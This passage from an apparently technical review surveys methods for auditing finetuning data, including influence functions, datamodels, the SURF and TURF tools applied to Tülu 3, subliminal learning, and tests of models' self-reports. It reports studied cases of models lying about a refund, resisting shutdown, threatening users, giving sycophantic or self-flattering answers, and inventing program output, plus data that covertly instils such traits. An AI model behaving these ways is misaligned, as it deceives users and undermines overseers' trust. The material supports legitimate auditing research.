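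The gap arises because the influence formula approximates a curve with a straight line. With extra weight ε on the 10, the exact estimate is (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), which equals 2.5 when ε is −1/5. The formula uses the slope of this curve at ε = 0 for the whole change. But removing the 10 also removes its share of the loss's curvature, which lowers the Hessian from 1 to 0.8, so the same pull moves the estimate by 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 instead of 1.2.

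This particular error shrinks quickly as datasets grow. With a thousand numbers, the predicted and true effects of removing one differ by 0.1%. The error grows again when an auditor predicts the effect of deleting a large part of the dataset at once.

### Approximations for language models

The Hessian has one row and one column for every weight in the model. The part covering just the 4,096-row weight matrix from the LoRA example has about 280 trillion entries. Every method for language models therefore replaces the Hessian with something smaller, and the methods differ mainly in what the substitute leaves out.

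Gradient similarity is the most simplified method. It sets the Hessian to the identity matrix, which leaves only a comparison between the gradients of the training example and the query (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026, *Under the Influence*). A training example scores highly if it pulls the weights in the same direction as the query. The method ignores the resistance from other examples, which mattered so much in the handwritten digits case.

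*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, a method developed at Google DeepMind that corrects gradients in several ways before comparing them. TrackStar divides each gradient component by its typical size, so that a few very active weights don't dominate. It then compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the similarities between gradients. It replaces the Hessian with a matrix describing how the compressed gradients vary together. Finally, it scales each gradient to length one, because examples with unusually large gradients otherwise rank near the top for many unrelated queries.

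If every query has the form "X is located in the following country", the gradients share a large component that reflects the template. TrackStar corrects for this by computing part of its matrix from the queries. Without this correction, the top results mostly resembled the template. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to search all 365 million passages in the initial training data of an 8-billion-parameter model.

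K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses the structure of the network to keep more of the curvature. For one layer, the gradient on a piece of text is a product of two parts: the activations coming into the layer and the error signal coming back from its output. K-FAC treats different layers as unrelated and also treats these two parts as statistically independent. The curvature for the layer then factors as

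G ≈ A ⊗ S

where A describes how the incoming activations vary together, S does the same for the error signals, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. To invert this product one needs only to invert A and S. For the 4,096-row matrix, that means two tables of 16.8 million entries instead of one of 280 trillion.

EK-FAC partly corrects the error introduced by the independence assumption. It keeps the main directions of variation that K-FAC finds but remeasures how much the gradients vary along each one, which takes another pass over the data. The Anthropic researchers used EK-FAC for their 52-billion-parameter model and found it about as accurate as a much slower iterative method. Sindlinger and colleagues found that the extra correction did not clearly improve attribution in their experiments and used plain K-FAC.

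Unrolling methods follow the training run itself. Each small training update is a differentiable formula. An example's weight enters that formula whenever the example is used, and the chain rule carries its effect through the later updates to the final model parameters. This works even if the model has not reached a minimum. Sindlinger and colleagues consider two such methods, MAGIC and SOURCE, closer in aim to leave-one-out retraining, but left them out because they are hard to apply to many queries. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes SOURCE as a compromise that combines unrolling with the kind of calculation behind the influence formula. It reports that SOURCE is more accurate when training happens in several stages, as it does in any finetuned model.

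Whichever approximation an auditor uses, the top examples may look nothing like the behaviour. Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard word-matching search method. BM25 was better at finding passages that state a given fact, but TrackStar's passages did more to raise the probability that the model would answer with that fact. Many of TrackStar's passages only reinforced a general expectation, such as which names or countries are common. Sindlinger and colleagues likewise found that influential examples were relevant on average but often lacked the property under study.

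Data attribution can rank a training example highly even when it looks unrelated to the behaviour being traced. Proponents see this as an advantage, since the data behind an unintended behaviour may not resemble it. But an auditor can't tell just by reading such an example whether it is a hidden cause or was ranked highly because of an error in the approximation.

### Datamodels and TRAK

A datamodel is a statistical summary of many real training runs. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, train models on random subsets of a dataset, measure the same output each time, and then fit a simple formula that predicts the output from the list of included examples:

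g(S′) = w₀ + Σ wᵢ · [1 if example i is in S′, otherwise 0]

Each weight wᵢ is the estimated contribution of one example. The fitting procedure minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights, which sets most of the unimportant ones to zero. The formula uses only whether each example was present, not its contents.

In the main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on half of a dataset of 50,000 images. The resulting formulas predicted the average output of models trained on new random halves almost perfectly. This is surprising because training a neural network is highly non-linear, and they regard why the formulas work so well as an open question.

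A datamodel describes a training procedure rather than one model. This is useful to a developer who plans to change the data and train again, but less useful for explaining an odd feature of a single finetuned model that other runs on the same data might not share. However, the method needs no gradients or Hessian, so the output can be anything measurable, including an LLM judge's score.

Few people can train thousands of models, so *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) estimates the effect of training examples with less computation. It treats the trained network as if it were linear near its final weights, with each example's gradient as its features. This turns the problem into logistic regression, where statisticians already have a good formula for the effect of leaving out one example. TRAK compresses the gradients with a random projection, applies the formula and averages the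 results over a few trained models. On image and text classification, it could match datamodels in a hundredth to a thousandth of the computing time.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK's errors mathematically. TRAK treats the network as linear, which introduces a substantial error but still allows it to distinguish highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Compressing the gradients too far can destroy that ability. The results formally cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most language models.

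Park and colleagues also introduced a common standard for judging these methods, the linear datamodeling score. The evaluator trains models on random subsets of the data and records each model's output. For each subset, the evaluator adds up the attribution scores of its examples to get a predicted output. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and real outputs, averaged over many queries. It is 1 if the method ranks the subsets perfectly and about 0 if it ranks them no better than random. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), for instance, uses 100 random halves of a small text dataset and the GPT-2 models trained on them.

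A high score shows that the attributions contain information about training. But a random half of the data rarely leaves out every example of one kind, which is what an auditor usually wants to do. Auditors therefore need a separate test of whether deleting the top-ranked examples changes the behaviour.

### Redundant examples

Leave-one-out effects can be zero for data that clearly cause a behaviour. Suppose a finetuning dataset contains two groups of examples, A and B. The model shows some bad behaviour 40% of the time if it is trained on A, B or both, and never if it is trained on neither.

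| Groups in the training data | How often the behaviour appears | What a linear datamodel predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 10% |
| Only A | 40% | 30% |
| Only B | 40% | 30% |
| Both | 40% | 50% |

Removing A from the full dataset leaves B, and the behaviour still appears 40% of the time. The leave-one-out effect of A is therefore zero, and so is that of B. An auditor who relied on these figures would conclude that neither group matters.

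A linear datamodel does better because it also learns from runs that lack both groups. If each group is present in a random half of the runs, the behaviour appears 40% of the time in runs with A. In runs without A, it appears 20% of the time on average, since half of those runs contain B. The datamodel therefore gives A a weight of 20 points, and B the same. It correctly predicts that removing both groups will lower the rate by 40 points, but wrongly predicts that removing only one will lower it by 20. No choice of weights can fit all four cases, because the effect of A depends on whether B is present.

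The result also depends on the size of the random subsets. If each group is present in 75% of the runs, its score falls to 10 points, and at 95% it falls to 2. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a picture of a plane against a blue sky. If every large subset contains enough similar pictures, the model always recognises the plane, and no single picture gets much credit. Smaller subsets reveal the effect of large groups but can hide the effect of a few rare examples.

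In practice, the groups are unknown, so the method includes or leaves out examples individually. Suppose any one of ten examples is enough to produce a behaviour. A random half of the data lacks all ten in only about one run in a thousand, while a random tenth lacks all ten in about 35% of runs. An auditor who suspects a pattern spread across many examples should therefore train on small subsets, or include and remove whole groups at a time.

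The influence formula has a similar weakness. It scores a group by adding up its members' scores, and the total can be badly wrong. Even in the five-number example above, removing the 4 from the full list leaves the mean at 4, so its leave-one-out effect is zero. But once the 10 is gone, removing the 4 lowers the mean from 2.5 to 2.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested how redundancy affects data attribution in finetuned language models. They used LoRA to teach a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so that they knew which documents had taught each one. With one document per fact, the attribution method TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With fifty documents per fact, fewer than 10% of the right documents appeared among its top fifty results. EK-FAC, another attribution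 method, fell less, from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the question reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero.

Some of this decline may come from redundancy in the training data rather than errors in the approximations. When fifty documents contain the same fact, removing one probably changes very little, so even a perfect estimate of the leave-one-out effect would be close to zero.

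Yu and colleagues did, however, find an error that can be corrected. With the usual loss, the gradient for a word shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the word, so the formula gives the least weight to what the model learned best. If finetuning has taught the model to predict a word with 99% confidence, that word's gradient is a hundredth of the size it would be without this factor. Yu and colleagues removed the factor by computing gradients of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and then scored each document by its ten highest-scoring words instead of averaging over all of them. Together, the two changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

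This result is encouraging for auditors of finetuning data, although the task was much easier than most audits. Each answer was a single word or symbol, and BM25 also did well throughout because the invented names appeared in both the questions and the documents. An auditor looking for a habit such as flattering the user would have no such name to search for.

### Assumptions that neural networks break

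The derivation of the influence formula assumes that training reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Neither is usually true of a neural network. Developers stop training early to save computing time and avoid overfitting, so the slope of the loss is not zero at the final weights. If they then left out an example and continued training, the model would change partly because it had trained for longer.

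Small, zero or negative curvature causes problems because the formula divides by the curvature. If the curvature in some direction is 0.001, the inverse Hessian multiplies any gradient component in that direction by 1,000. If the curvature is zero, the inverse does not exist. Negative curvature reverses the sign, so a helpful example appears harmful. Large networks have many directions with curvature near zero because they have enough weights to fit the same data in many ways.

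Researchers usually deal with this by replacing H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation to H whose curvature is never negative, and λI adds a small positive curvature, called damping, in every direction. This makes the inverse well behaved, but researchers have to choose λ. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, note that too small a value can make the results much less accurate and that there is often no ground truth to tune it against.

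Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much different sources of error contribute to the gap between influence function estimates and leave-one-out retraining. Most of the gap came from the damping term, stopping before convergence, and retraining from a fresh start instead of from the trained weights. The errors from the straight-line approximation and from inverting the matrix were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

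Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give accurate answers to a different question. They call the quantity being estimated the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of weights that minimises

(1/n) Σ D(outputs at θ, current outputs) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − current θ‖²

where D measures how far the model's outputs on the training data have moved. In words, the model adjusts to a little more or less of example z while keeping its other outputs and its weights close to what they are now. This is well defined even for a network that has not converged. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) adopts the same reading and treats influence as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, and not as a direct prediction of retraining without it.

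The reply justifies the mathematics but weakens the original argument. Proponents first asked what would happen if someone removed the data and retrained the model, which is also what a developer wants to know before deleting anything. A local adjustment to the finished model may rank the examples in much the same order, but the theory doesn't guarantee this. The Anthropic researchers acknowledge the limitation and expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations inside a model during training.

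Finetuning may be a more favourable case than the ones Bae and colleagues studied. A developer who removes some finetuning data retrains from the same pretrained model rather than from random weights. A short finetuning run may not move far from that model, so retraining should differ less from a local adjustment. Finetuning runs are also short enough to make unrolling more practical. But finetuning datasets are small, so deleting a suspicious group can remove a large share of the data, and the straight-line approximation is worst for large changes.

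Proponents can also partly answer the objection about additivity. Datamodels trained on small subsets can assign influence to redundant groups, and an auditor can add up the scores of similar examples before comparing them with the rest. Neither method captures cases in which two groups produce a behaviour only together.

### Attribution needs a query

An auditor has to choose a behaviour before computing I(z) or fitting a datamodel, because the formula for I(z) contains the gradient of f and a datamodel predicts f. For the model trained on outdated bird names, an auditor could trace the answer "It is 1850" to the training data only after somebody had asked the model what year it was. Similarly, Anthropic could have tried to trace a lie about a refund only after the vending-machine simulation had revealed it.

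*Concept Influence* also requires the query to be differentiable with respect to the model's weights. An LLM judge's average score does not qualify, because the model first has to produce whole answers for the judge to read. The usual substitute is the log-probability of answers the auditor has already collected, although researchers can also query a trait instead of a sentence. A poor substitute produces an accurate ranking of training examples for the wrong behaviour. For example, if the auditor is investigating dishonesty but the collected answers are also rude, the top examples may be the ones that taught rudeness.

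One remedy is to compare two answers that differ only in the property of interest. Sindlinger and colleagues scored each training sentence for its influence on a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", and subtracted its influence on the incorrect "The boy hurt herself". If a training example supports both sentences equally, as one about boys or injuries might, its influence cancels out. To trace dishonesty, an auditor could compare a false reply to a customer with a true one of the same length and tone.

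Data attribution does not have to start from scratch for each new query. TrackStar stores a compressed gradient for each training example and can reuse it for every later query, and a developer who has kept the models trained for a datamodel can test them on a new prompt. An auditor could therefore trace hundreds of candidate behaviours, but would still need a way to identify those candidates.

One kind of influence score needs no outside query. Koh and Liang calculated each training example's influence on the model's loss on that same example, which is high when the model would predict the example badly without having trained on it. They reversed the labels on 10% of a set of emails marked as spam or not spam, and found the errors faster by checking the emails with the highest scores first than by starting with those with the highest loss. But this approach picks out examples that disagree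 with the rest of the data. If every response in a dataset uses an obsolete bird name, training on the other examples helps the model predict each one, so none of them is likely to stand out.

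## The case for reading the data itself

No single response in the bird-name dataset stands out, but a language model that read fifty responses together would probably notice that every name was out of date. It could do so before finetuning and without a query, and it could explain the problem in a sentence. An auditor with access to the data therefore has good reason to start by having a language model read it. Self-report and data attribution are then worth the extra effort only if they find things that this reading misses. That standard is harder to meet than it may sound, since in one retraining experiment an LLM judge identified the examples behind a behaviour better than EK-FAC did.

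*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses a simple version of this approach to predict misalignment before training. OpenAI's GPT-5 receives a dataset of 1,000 prompt-response pairs and reads 100 to 200 of them. Without a fixed list of patterns to look for, it reports any consistent pattern that could make a model behave badly and estimates how common the pattern is. In a dataset of sycophantic business advice, it reported that roughly 80–90% of the responses encouraged users to trust their instincts over evidence.

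A sample of this size is large enough to reveal a pattern found throughout the dataset, but too small to reliably catch a rare one. Tülu 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), learned to identify its maker from 220 of its roughly 940,000 training examples. A random sample of 200 would have about a 5% chance of including any of them. To find groups this small, an auditor needs a way to process every example.

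### Finding misplaced behaviours with SURF

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers assemble finetuning data from separate datasets, each meant to teach one thing, such as coding or refusing harmful requests. Each dataset also has incidental features, such as a style of wording, and a model can learn to produce the behaviour in response to one of these features. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model can evidently do the sum, but something about the question triggers a habit of contradicting the user.

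Their first tool, SURF, searches for misplaced behaviours like this by running the model. The auditor writes a rubric that describes a behaviour and when it would be out of place, such as contradicting a user who is right. SURF also needs a large set of attributes, each a short description of one property of a prompt, such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues took theirs from the prompts in Tülu 3's training data.

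In each round, the program draws up to five attributes at a time, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. The target model answers the prompt, and an LLM judge scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. A round typically tests 360 prompts. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far and gives each attribute a weight:

w(a) = the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have attribute a

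The next round draws attributes in proportion to these weights, so the search concentrates on the kinds of prompt that cause trouble. The scores usually level off within 5 to 15 rounds. Different searches find different kinds of prompt, so the researchers typically ran fifteen in parallel.

The researchers found misplaced behaviours in every model they tested. For Tülu 3, 85% of the final prompts drew an unwarranted contradiction and 47% drew unnecessary code. These figures measure how well the search worked, not how often ordinary users meet the problem. The failures were fairly robust to rewording the prompts, with the average failure rate still generally in the tens of per cent. Claude models failed much less often when Anthropic's published system prompts were added.

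SURF needs a rubric for much the same reason that attribution needs a query, but the rubric can be broad. For example, an auditor has to suspect that a model wrongly contradicts people, but doesn't have to guess that this happens when people ask about inventions.

### Tracing them to the data with TURF

The second tool, TURF, looks for the cause of a misplaced behaviour in the training data. Each dataset needs to be prepared only once. A language model reads every training pair and writes ten attributes of the prompt and ten of the response, which comes to about 9.4 million attributes of each kind for Tülu 3. TURF turns each attribute into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" end up in the same cluster. Murray and colleagues first tried representing whole prompts this way, but that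 method mixed up subject and style.

Given a prompt and the faulty response it produced, TURF works as follows:

1. One LLM judge lists ten attributes of the response without seeing the rubric. A second judge, which does see it, picks the three attributes most responsible for the violation. A single judge that saw the rubric tended to write empty descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions".
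2. For each of the three, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data.
3. It looks up the prompts that go with those responses and counts how many have an attribute in each cluster.
4. It finds the clusters that the faulty prompt's own attributes belong to. The attribute whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

TURF gives the auditor a sentence of the form "when the prompt has this feature, the model does that", and the training examples behind it. An influence score gives only the examples. However, TURF counts how often two features occur together, and a prompt feature that is common throughout the dataset can have a high count without causing the behavior. TURF also retrieves only training responses that resemble the faulty one, so it would probably fail on emergent misalignment, where the training responses look nothing like the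 faulty ones.

### What TURF found in Tülu 3

Tülu 3 suits this kind of study because Ai2 released all of its training data. The model sometimes answered with unrequested code, and SURF found that this happened when prompts used formal vocabulary. Of the 1,000 training responses TURF matched to this behaviour, 831 had prompts with formal, elaborate wording. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

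Tülu 3 also sometimes named Ai2 as the maker of other companies' language models. TURF traced this to the 220 identity prompts, with a count of 212. Those examples are all true, since Ai2 did make Tülu 3, but too few other examples show that different AI systems have different makers.

In a third case, the cause was a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of them ask about inventions that never happened. One asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response correctly says that he didn't. After training on these examples, Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod.

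Murray and colleagues confirmed this last explanation by retraining. The model denied fewer true inventions when they either removed false-invention examples or added examples that confirmed true ones. In every version, it still rejected more than 90% of the false inventions. Leaving the larger dataset out of the training mix also lowered the general rate of denial, which suggests that the 250 examples were not the only cause.

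They also retrained models to study a harmless behaviour. Tülu 3 tends to end its answers to two-part maths questions with "I hope it is correct", and more than 100,000 of its training examples fit this pattern. Models trained on versions of the data without the phrase never used it.

The researchers tested another habit by changing the prompt instead of the data. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths data. In that dataset, 65% of the responses use SymPy, a mathematics program that Tülu 3 can't run. When they added LaTeX to other maths questions without changing their meaning, the model used SymPy 50% more often. Its accuracy fell because it made up the program's output.

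The evidence for the "elucidate" and identity cases is weaker because it rests on which features occur together in the data. All of these cases also involve prompt-response pairs. Tülu 3 later went through preference training and reinforcement learning. The habits generally survived, but this training strengthened some and weakened others, and the researchers couldn't predict which.

### Side effects that are hard to see in the data

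The Tülu 3 patterns are easy to understand once someone has pointed them out. Ye and colleagues gave readers a harder test by collecting 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary finetuning data but increase one of eight behaviours, such as threatening the user or resisting shutdown. One consists of everyday questions with no connection to distress, yet a model finetuned on it answers criticism with repeated apologies. Three language models each read this dataset and tried to pick its effect from the eight behaviours, and all three got it wrong. All three missed the intended behaviour for 20% of the datasets in the collection.

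Ye and colleagues compared human and machine auditors on 64 of the datasets, eight for each behaviour. The human results come from 21 machine-learning researchers, who each read eight datasets and chose from the same list. They first saw ten examples from a dataset and could open all 150, and their median time was 2.6 minutes. They scored 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. An answer was correct if it named any behaviour that the dataset increased, and most of the datasets increased several. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 86% on the same measure.

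The result supports using a language model rather than a person as the reader, but 86% overstates how well the model understood the data. If only the intended behaviour counts, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When the model missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets increased. If any increased behaviour counts, an auditor who always gave that answer without reading the data would have scored about 67%, which is better than the researchers did.

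Real audits also don't come with a list that includes the right answer. When a language model had to come up with four possible side effects itself, none matched the intended behaviour for 19% of the datasets in the collection. This figure may slightly understate the model's performance, because it could have named a different effect that the dataset also had. Using a larger model did not reliably help.

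Better readers could still improve on these scores. For 72% of the datasets, the side effect also appeared in all five other models that Ye and colleagues finetuned, so it seems to depend mostly on the data. The same was true for 53% of the datasets that all three readers missed. For some datasets, the effect didn't reappear even when the researchers finetuned on them again. In such cases, an auditor can at best learn from the data that an effect is possible, and has to examine the finetuned model to know whether it happened.

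### Predicting effects from a base model's activations

Another way to use a language model before finetuning is to measure how the data affect its internal activations, without asking for its opinion of them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, run the base model on every training example and record its activations at the last token. They average these at each layer and add the average to the model's activations while it answers test questions:

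a′ = a + αh

where a is the usual activation, h is the average over the training data, and α sets how strongly to apply it. If the model now names pandas as its favourite animal more often, they predict that finetuning on the data will have the same effect. No weights change. On Qwen3-14B, the procedure took about 450 seconds, compared with roughly 1,700 to 2,500 for finetuning.

The test used four datasets that each shift the model's preferences, although their text has no visible connection to those preferences. A keyword search and a reading by GPT-4o flagged none of them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each item as its favourite.

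| Favourite | Before finetuning | Predicted | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The prediction had the right direction in three of the four cases, but it was far too low for Reagan and completely wrong for New York City. An auditor could use it as a warning but not to forecast the size of an effect. The figures may also be too favourable, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of values for α and reported the best result. An auditor who doesn't yet know the outcome can't tell which value is best. Every example in these datasets carried the bias, and the researchers expect mixed data to be harder.

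Like data attribution, the method is limited because the auditor must choose the test questions. An auditor would not think to ask a customer-service model about pandas unless they already suspected something.

### Subliminal learning

The idea for such datasets comes from research on subliminal learning, in which one model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the text has nothing to do with the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After they finetuned a "student" model on the numbers, it was more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Misalignment can spread the same way, even after someone filters out every visible reference to it.

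Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain this. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on anything the teacher generates moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, even if the numbers have no meaning that a reader could discover.

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. Most training examples correlate slightly, positively or negatively, with a given behaviour, even if they are about something else, and many slight positive correlations can add up to a large effect. If 1,000 examples each raised the log-odds of an answer by 0.005, and these effects simply added, the model would go from giving that answer 1% of the time to giving it about 60% of the time. A reader who judged the examples one by one would have no reason to object to any of them.

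It is unclear how common subliminal learning is in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) ties the effect to LoRA, and earlier studies found none when finetuning changed all of a model's weights. But in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), fully finetuned students still generated cats more often than the original model did. Even an effect mostly limited to LoRA would matter to auditors, because many people finetune this way.

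### Do the other methods work where reading fails?

Data attribution compares gradients, and self-report draws on the finetuned weights, so neither depends on a person or a language model seeing the pattern in the text. Both could work on data in which no reader can find the pattern, but there is little direct evidence of this so far.

Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, ran the most direct test of attribution. They used three small models, with three favourite animals for each, and ranked the teacher's number sequences with several attribution methods. They then trained new students on each tenth of the ranking. If the ranking is accurate, students trained on the top tenth should pick up the teacher's preference and those trained on the bottom tenth should not.

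EK-FAC was the most consistent of the attribution methods, but its success varied by model and animal. For Qwen2.5-3B and a preference for dogs, the top-ranked 30% of the sequences had the full effect of the dataset. The ranking was much less informative for elephants, and for OLMo-3-7B it was almost useless for every animal except dogs. Scoring individual tokens instead of whole sequences worked better, perhaps because the signal is in a few tokens scattered across many sequences. Weckbecker and colleagues found no explanation for the differences between models and animals. They also knew which animal to use as the query, but an auditor would not.

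Trained self-report has had some success with data that are hard to read. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on models finetuned on encoded harmful data, using a language model to condense the adapter's reports into five guesses about each model. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of attempts, and seven of the nine models had at least one successful attempt. The reports described the models' willingness to help with harmful requests but never mentioned the encoding.

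In a subtler case, Kutsyk and Zieliński finetuned a model only to answer prompts about numbers with the names of former German cities, such as Danzig, and it began to bring up German nationalism. An LLM judge found that 37 of 500 reports from the introspection adapter described this broader behavior, compared with 13 from the adapter they had trained specifically for that model. A language model reading the data would probably notice the German names but might not predict the nationalism.

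There is also evidence that an auditor can find subliminally learned traits in the weights without knowing what to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, used one teacher model to generate datasets for several tasks and finetuned the same base model on each. The weight changes for the tasks differ between datasets, but the change due to the trait stays nearly the same, so the researchers looked for the change that was most consistent across datasets. When they amplified it, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated prompts. The method requires several datasets from the same teacher, and an auditor may have only one.

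No published study seems to have tested a trained adapter on subliminal-learning data. Nor does any seem to have tried self-report or attribution on the collection that Ye and colleagues built, which they tested only with auditors that read the data. An experiment on their collection would be practical because 82% of the datasets also affect Qwen3-14B, which already has introspection adapters. It would be most informative to start with the datasets that all three auditors missed.

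## Are models' reports about themselves true?

If researchers ran that experiment and a finetuned model reported a side effect that every reader of its data had missed, they would still have to decide whether to believe the report. A report such as "I play down fire risks" is accurate if the model does play down the risks when people ask about fires. But it may be accurate only because most language models do the same, in which case an outsider could have guessed it without asking the model. A report can also be accurate and hard to guess without identifying which training examples taught the model the behaviour.

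There is fairly good evidence that models' reports about themselves can match their behaviour. The evidence that these reports contain information an outsider could not work out is mixed, and there is very little evidence that they identify the finetuning data.

### Self-descriptions that would fit any assistant

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether twelve models from six companies could predict their own behaviour on nine public evaluations of things such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. Each evaluation measures a rate in each of many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, the conditions are exam subjects, and the rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

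The researchers asked each model to predict its rates, then computed the correlation between the predictions and the measurements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. They asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", because a model with information about itself should do better when the question is about itself.

| What the model saw | Its answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
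|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, so removing the model from the question made no detectable difference. The best predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which gave a correlation of 0.53. Models also showed no advantage in predicting from their own records. When a model saw its measured rates under other conditions, it scored 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.28 from the same records.

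One check tested whether models can report how they differ from other models, which is mostly what an auditor of finetuning data wants to know. For each condition, the researchers took the difference between a model's answer about itself and its answer about AI agents in general. They then correlated this with the difference between the model's real rate and the average for other models. The correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, and none was distinguishable from zero.

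The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Models seem to answer "Would you?" mostly with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", and the general question with an estimate of frequency. An auditor who asks a model whether finetuning has made it dishonest should expect an answer biased towards no.

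The study tested ordinary released assistants, which may have fewer unusual habits to report than a model finetuned on a narrow dataset. But on some tests of agents that use tools, up to about 97% of the reliable variation was specific to the model, and the self-reports still did not reflect it. Larger models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate, although the study could not rule out a small improvement. It did not test introspection adapters.

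### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach models about themselves. They used a set of Anthropic's yes-or-no questions in 151 categories to measure how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when the endorsing answer was "yes" than when it was "no". This gap varies widely between models. They then finetuned four models on records of their own answers and tested them on 40 categories left out of the finetuning.

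The table shows how well each model predicted its gap, as a correlation, and how much finetuning changed the gap itself.

| Model | Before finetuning | After, compared with its new behaviour | After, compared with its old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
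| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models got better at predicting their own behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour, because the same weights produce both the predictions and the behaviour. A model can therefore end up describing how it behaved before the training. Blandfort and Pawar think this partly happened to Llama, whose behaviour changed the most, although in their figures Qwen, not Llama, made predictions that fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. An introspection adapter largely avoids the problem because an auditor can detach it before measuring the model's behaviour.

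The gains were also narrow. On the test of demographic bias, the correlation for Gemma's self-reports rose by 0.41. But finetuning had also made Gemma more typical, so the correlation for predictions based on other models' behaviour rose by 0.12, leaving a gain of 0.29 specific to Gemma. The researchers then trained Gemma to predict its difference from a typical language model ("how many more or fewer times would you answer Yes?"), and the gain specific to Gemma rose to 0.40. The same training gave DeepSeek no such gain on that test. No version of the training improved self-reports across all the evaluations.

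In another version, the models learned to predict a property of their answer to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation for its general self-reports rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's activations on a prompt already contain information about the coming answer, whereas no single prompt makes the model represent a habit that spans many situations. If so, finetuning could teach such habits only as a list of memorised facts.

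Introspection adapters are evidence against the strong version of this idea. They sometimes correctly name habits of models that weren't used to train the adapters, which a memorised list could not supply. Finetuning on a narrow dataset may leave a trace in the activations on almost any prompt, while an ordinary assistant's habits may not.

### A rule the model follows but doesn't list

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, could report a rule it had learned from finetuning. The finetuning data were 900 recipes that used substitutes for garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar, without mentioning a rule. After finetuning, the share of dishes for which the model chose none of the five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when the model was asked to list ingredients a traditional chef would use but it would avoid, the average number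 of the five it named fell from 0.48 to 0.16.

The result shows that the model acquired a rule and became less likely to mention what the rule forbids. This is not a loss of self-knowledge, because the original model had no such rule to know about and scored 0.48 just by naming common ingredients.

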